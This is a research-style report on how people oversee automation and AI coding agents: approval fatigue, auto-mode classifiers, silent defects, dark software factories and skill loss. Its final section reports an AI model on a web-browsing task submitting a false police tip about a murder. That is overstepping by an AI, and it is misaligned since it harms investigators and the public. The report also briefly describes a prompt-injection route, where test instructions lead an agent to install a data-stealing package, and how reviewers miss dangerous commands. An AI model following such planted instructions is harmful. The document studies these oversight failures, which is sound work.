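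Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their mental skills, and that those who let their minds wander lose them. This is plausible, but the study can't establish it because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. A pilot who was always weak at navigation might also find it harder to follow the computer. The correlations are also imprecise because the study had only 16 volunteers.

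The finding about hand skills is better supported, since it matches the 1971 experiment, but it depends on thorough early training. Someone hired to watch the machine after the automation arrives may never have had the feel for the cut that a machinist with ten years at a hand-controlled lathe may keep. Bainbridge worried about this in 1983, when former manual operators were still running many automated plants.

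### How often should someone look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Looking rarely at a machine that rarely fails may be the best use of a person's attention. A researcher can't show that someone looks too little without first working out how often that person should look.

A person can miss faults even while dividing their attention well. Suppose a warning stays on a screen for ten seconds, and the person's other work makes it best to look once every 30 seconds. Someone who follows that schedule will see only a third of the warnings. By this argument, the low detection rates in Parasuraman's experiment do not show that people divided their attention badly.

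*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports that participants with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse overall but became more efficient over time. This adds to the doubt, because if growing complacency had caused their poor results, they should have got worse.

For a machine tool, the best interval between checks should depend on how reliable the machine is, and the calculation is short. Suppose that a check costs C, a fault begins on average every M hours, and an undetected fault costs D per hour. If someone checks every T hours, a fault runs for T/2 hours on average, so:

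cost per hour = C/T + DT/(2M)

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of late discovery. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(2CM/D)

The machine from the first section makes 120 parts an hour. A five-minute check by an operator who costs $60 an hour comes to $5. If each bad part costs $2, an undetected fault costs $240 an hour.

| Average time between faults | Best interval between checks | Checks per 100 hours | Cost of checks and scrap per hour |
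|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2.0 hours | 49 | $4.90 |
| 400 hours | 4.1 hours | 24 | $2.45 |
| 1,600 hours | 8.2 hours | 12 | $1.22 |
| 10,000 hours | 20.4 hours | 5 | $0.49 |

A machine that becomes four times as reliable needs half as many checks, so an owner who cuts them to a quarter, in proportion to the faults, will cut too far. If a bad part cost $200 instead of $2, the least reliable machine would need a check every 12 minutes, and a sensor would probably be cheaper than a person.

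Small errors in the checking interval matter little. Checking half or twice as often as the best schedule raises the cost by 25%, while checking a tenth as often makes it about five times as high. So it is hardly worth arguing over whether an operator who checks every six hours instead of every four is complacent, but the question does matter if the operator has stopped checking. The formula also assumes that each check catches any fault present, and that the person deciding how often to check bears the costs of both checks and faults, though an operator who skips a check doesn't usually pay for the scrap.

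M, the average time between faults, is the hardest number to obtain because people have to judge reliability from experience. Suppose a machine has run for 400 hours without a fault. If faults arrive at random, a machine that averaged one every 133 hours would still have a 5% chance of such a record. An owner who wants to allow for that should check about every 2.4 hours instead of every 4.1.

People often rely on much less evidence. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, when a team of track workers walked back from a job after lunch without having the line closed to trains. They had made the walk safely earlier that day and assumed it would be safe again, though one safe walk was almost no evidence about the next. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor.

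## How people supervise AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the result, and repeats. A language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. To fix a billing program, for example, an agent might search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again.

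Unlike an NC tape, an agent's moves are not fixed in advance, so a good run yesterday says less about today's. A person can check the agent at several points:

| When | What the person sees | What this check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The agent's plan | Mistakes in carrying it out |
| Before each action | A request to run a command or edit a file | The effects of a command that looks routine |
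| During the work | A running log, with the option to interrupt | Anything that happens while the person looks away |
| After the work | The finished change to the code | Faults that depend on code outside the change |
| When the program runs | Test results and the program's behavior | Any behavior that nobody tries |

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand, 67% look at its logs or reasoning, and 39% use another tool or agent to check. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52% check the result once it has finished.

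Checking each of a coding agent's actions takes a lot of time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, a person gives about four instructions, and the agent takes about ten actions after each. Carefully approving all 40 actions, at 30 seconds each, would take 20 minutes. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to build but only 20% of those about how to build it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts on the task, compared with five for novices, so the people best able to judge the work also let the agent do the most between instructions.

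### Auto-approval and interruptions

Auto-approve lets an agent act without asking the user to confirm each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

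Anthropic thinks newcomers approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But oversight decay could produce the same figures. Users may have stopped reading requests after a run of good results, and may interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

The interruption figures probably leave out refused permission requests, which also stop the agent. Counting them would make the comparison less favorable to experienced users. According to Anthropic's later data, users refuse 3% of these requests. If we assume three requests per turn, users would refuse at least one in about 9% of turns. Newcomers might therefore stop the agent in up to 14% of turns, counting both refusals and interruptions. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% thus need not mean that people step in more often overall.

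Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced group is also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work would mostly have quit before reaching that many. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have approved each action only because they hadn't changed the setting.

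Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, it was reasonable to intervene less. On the company's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement when there was none.

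Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how many of the agent's mistakes each group missed. A log of approvals and interruptions doesn't show this, but an experimenter can measure it by planting mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer many permission requests may start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" removed the benefit of working faster.

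Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Refusals may have fallen because agents proposed fewer bad commands or because users paid less attention. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine.

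Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

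The fall resembles the vigilance decrement in laboratory watchkeeping, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of it. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage anything of their own. Programmers might be more careful with their own files, though they see far fewer than one dangerous command per session.

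Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, decides whether each one can go ahead. It blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers caught only six that it missed, so both together would have caught 943:

| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 89.0% |
| Both | 89.6% |

Adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have gained about half a percentage point. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, though, and a classifier that stopped too many harmless commands would give users a reason to turn it off. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action.

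Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a trial in March, and on August 14 the company began making it the default for most individual and team plans. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic says in *Running auto mode in production* that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. New users no longer start with manual approval, so later figures on auto-approval will not be comparable with those from February.

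The classifier works somewhat like a stop motion on a loom, since it halts the agent when it recognizes a particular kind of danger. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that it was better than constant approval, but noted the 11% of commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation. He was more worried about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads. For example, the instructions for running a program's tests might tell the agent to install a package that steals data, and he couldn't see how a classifier would catch that.

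Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the experiment's finding, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Many users were already avoiding permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of them. Requests that didn't tell the user enough contributed to 31, including some of the 80. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" approves whatever is in that file, but the request doesn't show its contents.

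A firm can instead reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of an 84% reduction when the agent worked in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without asking. A session with 50 requests would have eight, and the user might still read the last one before answering it. But this is safe only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

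Another option is to ask people to approve plans instead of individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently read at least some of them. But a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach, and a good plan can still contain a badly written command.

### When the finished code looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the next point at which someone can catch a mistake, when the agent has finished. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

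Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so it would be a poor guide to which code needs another look.

Most participants did try to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

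| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the task's example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal it. The participant had to think of the refund test or notice the error in the code. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for.

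Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair, so the gap doesn't show that slower reviewers find more. More skilled programmers did seem to fix more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

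A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, or 50%. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, or 9%. This fits the laboratory work on complacency, but those 11 results came from only six people. Even if the results were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 41%. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with 8% of participants fixing the hardest defect and 75% the easiest. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure.

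Feedback may better explain why participants improved. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did about the same number of checks but chose them better. Practice may account for some of the increase.

Programmers at work might do better than the participants, because they know their own code and have more to lose. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. But programmers at work might also do worse, because four of the six tasks contained a defect, which gave participants much more reason for suspicion than a good agent gives its users. The sessions were also too short to show what happens after months of good results.

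### More code than people can review

In Anthropic's data on business customers, auto mode users produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. If the hours available for review stay the same, each change gets about 20% less time, just as a machinist given more lathes has less time for each one. Osmani describes review as the one step that takes much effort in a process where generating and testing code take almost none.

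One option is to have another agent review the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent included the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. A model from five months earlier did so in 47.7% of cases.

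Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before anyone accepted the change, and together with the best agent they would have caught 82.1%. If people and agents missed bugs independently, the figure would be about 86%. The agent found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64% of those they had missed, so some bugs are hard for both. The test couldn't include bugs that nobody has found, so both people and agents may catch a smaller share than these figures show.

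Yang and colleagues then tested the agents on 800 changes from two large private code collections at one company. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in this code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source programs. Finding the rest took knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large changes. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part in review.

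*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can, and that people should keep only high-stakes decisions, such as long-lived design choices and security-critical parts of regulated systems. Agents already review routine changes such as updates to outside libraries, which leaves people more time for other work. But the results on private code weaken the claim that agents can handle everything except high-stakes decisions, because a change that looks routine may depend on a rule that nobody gave the agent.

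### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to pursue their own goals while approving the agent's actions, following its long output and anticipating harm. Like Bainbridge's operators, they also lose practice at the work and become less able to judge the next request.

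They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as success, training will favor plans that read well. Later users will find the output even easier to approve without thinking. This could happen without developers intending it, but only if nobody checks the approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was right.

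Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work, and the user reviews it as a whole |
| Behavioral monitoring | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the user catches |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the underlying task without AI |
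| Workload and scheduling | The employer enforces breaks and rotates people between tasks |
| Role design | Someone who benefits from an approval does not give it |

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that planting errors is practical. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. Friction has a drawback too, since users may dislike the systems that make them think hardest.

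Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that people rarely read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface can fix an overlong shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will not need oversight. They respond that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on human preferences would pass on the mistakes of worn-down raters.

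The case is stronger for fatigue within a session than for lasting damage. Much of the evidence of lasting damage comes from users' own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at overseeing an agent during the study, although they had feedback that most users never receive.

The remedies also conflict less with Anthropic's approach than one might expect from the word "friction". Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for such rules. They recommend automated checks and reviewing work in batches, which both reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic and Mitchell's group disagree more about what the user should do with the time saved, because auto mode lets the user leave and Mitchell's group wants the user to stay in practice.

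### Software that nobody has read

Some firms let agents work overnight but keep human review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents run through the night and return finished pull requests for people to review in the morning, much as a machine shop might inspect parts made overnight before shipping them. In a dark software factory, only machines check the code before it ships.

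StrongDM is the best-documented case. According to Stanford Law School, the three engineers who announced its method in February 2026 write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores, while agents do everything else. *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (Osmani, 2026) argues that people still exercise judgment in such a system, but at a different point. At StrongDM, they apply it to the specifications and tests instead of the code. Because the company sells software that controls access to other systems, even *The End of Code Review* might recommend that a person review some of StrongDM's code.

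The scenarios produce a score instead of a simple pass or fail. *Software Factory paradigm*, a set of notes on StrongDM's method, describes this score as the success rate across many observed runs, which the company calls "satisfaction." If 3,000 independent runs of a scenario all succeed, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A person could never check that often, and the tests stay equally thorough however many times they run.

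But if no scenario combines a charge with a refund, the billing error from *Looks Fine to Me* could pass every run. Participants in that study failed to produce evidence that revealed the defect in about half of the tasks with silent defects. StrongDM's engineers have more time and can keep every good scenario they write, so they should do better. However, agents also built the imitations of Slack and other services that the tests use. If an agent misunderstood how Slack behaves, the product and the test could share the mistake.

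Other examples are harder to classify. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* describes replacing old business systems without a person writing or reviewing the code. Such replacements may suit this method better than most work because a team can run the same inputs through the old and new systems and compare the results. Pacheco (2026) reports in *Software Factory* that 20% to 30% of pull requests at Warp, which makes a terminal program for developers, go through software factories. Pacheco uses the term for any large system of agents that people direct at a high level, so people may still read these pull requests.

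By late 2026, most of the public evidence on dark factories came from descriptions by the firms that run them. These descriptions show that a small team can produce working software this way. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many defects reached customers or how long each one went unnoticed.

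## Skill loss among people who work with AI

When a customer reports a fault in software that no person has read, somebody may have to read it, and that person may not have written any code for a year.

People who work with AI might struggle without it for three reasons. They may have lost a skill they once had. They may never have learned it, because AI did the work from their first day. Or they may still have the skill but do worse whenever the tool is off, perhaps because they are used to waiting for its prompts. An employer needs to know which reason applies, because a dip that passes in a few weeks is a much smaller problem than a skill nobody on the staff ever learned.

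### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who used such a system performed when it was off.

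Four Polish centers introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on, so doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

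Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The result was about the same after adjusting for patients' age and sex. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

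The drop varied a lot between centers:

| Center | Detection before AI | Detection afterwards, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Centers 1 and 3 account for about four-fifths of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a center with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. If it were, the centers with low rates should have improved, but they also got slightly worse.

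### Different patients or less careful doctors?

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which left the centers with more time for people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since they had less screening to do, but the new patients could have been less likely to have adenomas. The reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of cases, so a statistical adjustment can't fully account for such a difference.

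The examinations with AI raise the same doubt. Doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3% of these examinations, also below the original 28.4%. An earlier randomized trial found that this system raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had become worse only when the AI was off, detection with it on should have been about 34%. Either the doctors also looked less carefully with the AI on, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

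It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods, about 6 per 100 examinations. But these were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which the journal published after the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may have been reallocating their skill. A doctor who leaves some of the search for growths to AI may take more care exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That is possible, but the study didn't measure whether those parts of the work improved.

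In another letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov feared that the harm could be wider than the study showed. Its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. The letter also cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, as if they were looking for its marks instead of polyps. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, but called their work "hypothesis-generating."

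### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

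| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but that is mostly because the three who had found polyps least often at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last period. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were about the same.

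Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors still had the skill, and their detection might have recovered once they stopped using AI permanently.

That explanation is plausible, but the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

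A longer study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years and found that their performance in examinations without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons.

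*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only the Polish study. Lasting skill loss among experienced doctors therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025, though a temporary loss is still possible.

### Learning a new programming library

Unlike experienced doctors, beginners who work with AI may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

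The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People without AI had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out each one themselves. The machine operators in Toby Wall's factory studies also seem to have learned from dealing with faults.

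Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
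| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. But people chose their own approach, and those who wanted to understand Trio may have both asked better questions and remembered more. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

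The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they didn't need it for their jobs. In two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the comparison group used AI despite being told to work without it.

### Understanding an agent's code

A chat assistant leaves more of the work to the user than a coding agent does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

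Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Those who automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less, though they may also have been less interested in the task.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, they found that these students did worse. This adjustment is less reliable than the direct comparison, because code quality depended partly on which tool the student had used.

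For some questions, students had to recall what was in their code without looking at it, which a reviewer rarely has to do. For others, they had to predict what would happen if a particular piece of code changed. The prediction questions are probably closer to spotting a mistake, and they were the only type on which the agent users did not do clearly worse.

### From fractions to programming contests

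People can perform worse on their own after only a few minutes with AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people solved fraction problems with or without AI, and then the researchers removed the AI without warning. The group that had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and the other group solved 77%.

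Most of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the few who had not used the AI at all solved 89%. The AI can't have taught that last group anything, so their high score must reflect chance or the kind of people who ignored it. Chance or differences between people could also explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

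Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI group had probably practiced less or was less willing to try once the help was gone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar result with logic puzzles. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse afterwards.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, a larger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with better results without AI.

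This could mean that strong programmers learn from AI, but anyone whose skills had suffered badly would have been less likely to qualify. The researchers also had to infer AI use from people's practice records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the wider problem that controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, while usage logs cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned.

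### Anthropic's engineers

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The survey respondents said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work on average, though more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

Some worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." Supervising Claude takes coding skills, which may fade if Claude does the coding. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about process plants. One engineer said that tracking down a difficult bug by hand also teaches you how the rest of the system works, and that you learn much less of this when Claude goes straight to the problem. In the survey, 55% used Claude for debugging every day.

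Other engineers were less concerned. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they could regain them if needed. A senior engineer, who had learned to program without AI, said they would have worried more earlier in their career.

These are informed opinions, but Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The engineers may also be poor judges of which skills they have kept.

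### Measuring whether people catch AI's mistakes

Most of these studies tested whether people could do the task themselves, often after very little time with AI:

| People | Time with AI | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors | About three months, on some days | Looked for adenomas |
| Norwegian doctors | About 100 examinations or more for most | Looked for polyps |
| Programmers learning Trio | Up to 35 minutes | Answered questions, including some on debugging |
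| Students building a game | Up to 50 minutes | Answered questions about their code and extended it |
| People solving fractions | 10 to 15 minutes | Solved more fractions |

None of these studies measured how many planted mistakes people caught in an AI's work before and after a long period of using it. The debugging questions about Trio are the closest to such a test.

How much skill loss matters for oversight depends on the job. A doctor who notices a growth that the AI has missed is using the same skill as a doctor working alone, so the colonoscopy studies are evidence about oversight too. Writing and reviewing code are less alike. A programmer could forget how to write a function but still notice that a billing program ignores refunds. Researchers could test this with tasks like those in *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with silent defects described in the previous section, by giving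 them to the same programmers six months apart and seeing whether those who rely most on agents catch fewer defects the second time.

### Practice without AI and other remedies

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool. Both letters about the Polish study recommend it, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* calls for institutions to require it instead of leaving it to individuals. Some of Anthropic's engineers already solve problems without AI occasionally to maintain their skills.

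In the second period of the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the examinations without AI, so they were already getting a lot of practice. If their detection really did get worse, ordinary work without the tool was not enough to prevent it. Practice might help more with feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out. A clinic could have doctors review recorded examinations with known growths and then tell them which ones they missed.

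Some experimental evidence supports changing the kind of help that AI gives. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practiced math with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The results for people who asked for hints about fractions or explanations of Trio are consistent with this, but those people chose their approaches themselves.

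Some AI products already have learning modes, which Shen and Tamkin mention but did not test. People may not choose these modes. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they said they understood their code less well. An employer that wants its staff to keep learning may therefore have to set aside time for it and accept that some work will take longer.

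## AI agents whose mistakes were found late

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

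Experiments with planted mistakes can show how many a person misses in an afternoon. Because incidents like this one are dated, they also show how long a real mistake lasted.

### The false tip

Anthropic had asked Claude to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page that asks the public for information about a murder, filling in the form is an obvious task to try.

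The tip was therefore a silent fault. Claude had arguably followed its instructions, and no alarm seems to have sounded at Anthropic. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide detectives. That limited the harm, but it also meant no detective asked where the tip came from.

The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, so quicker reporting could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

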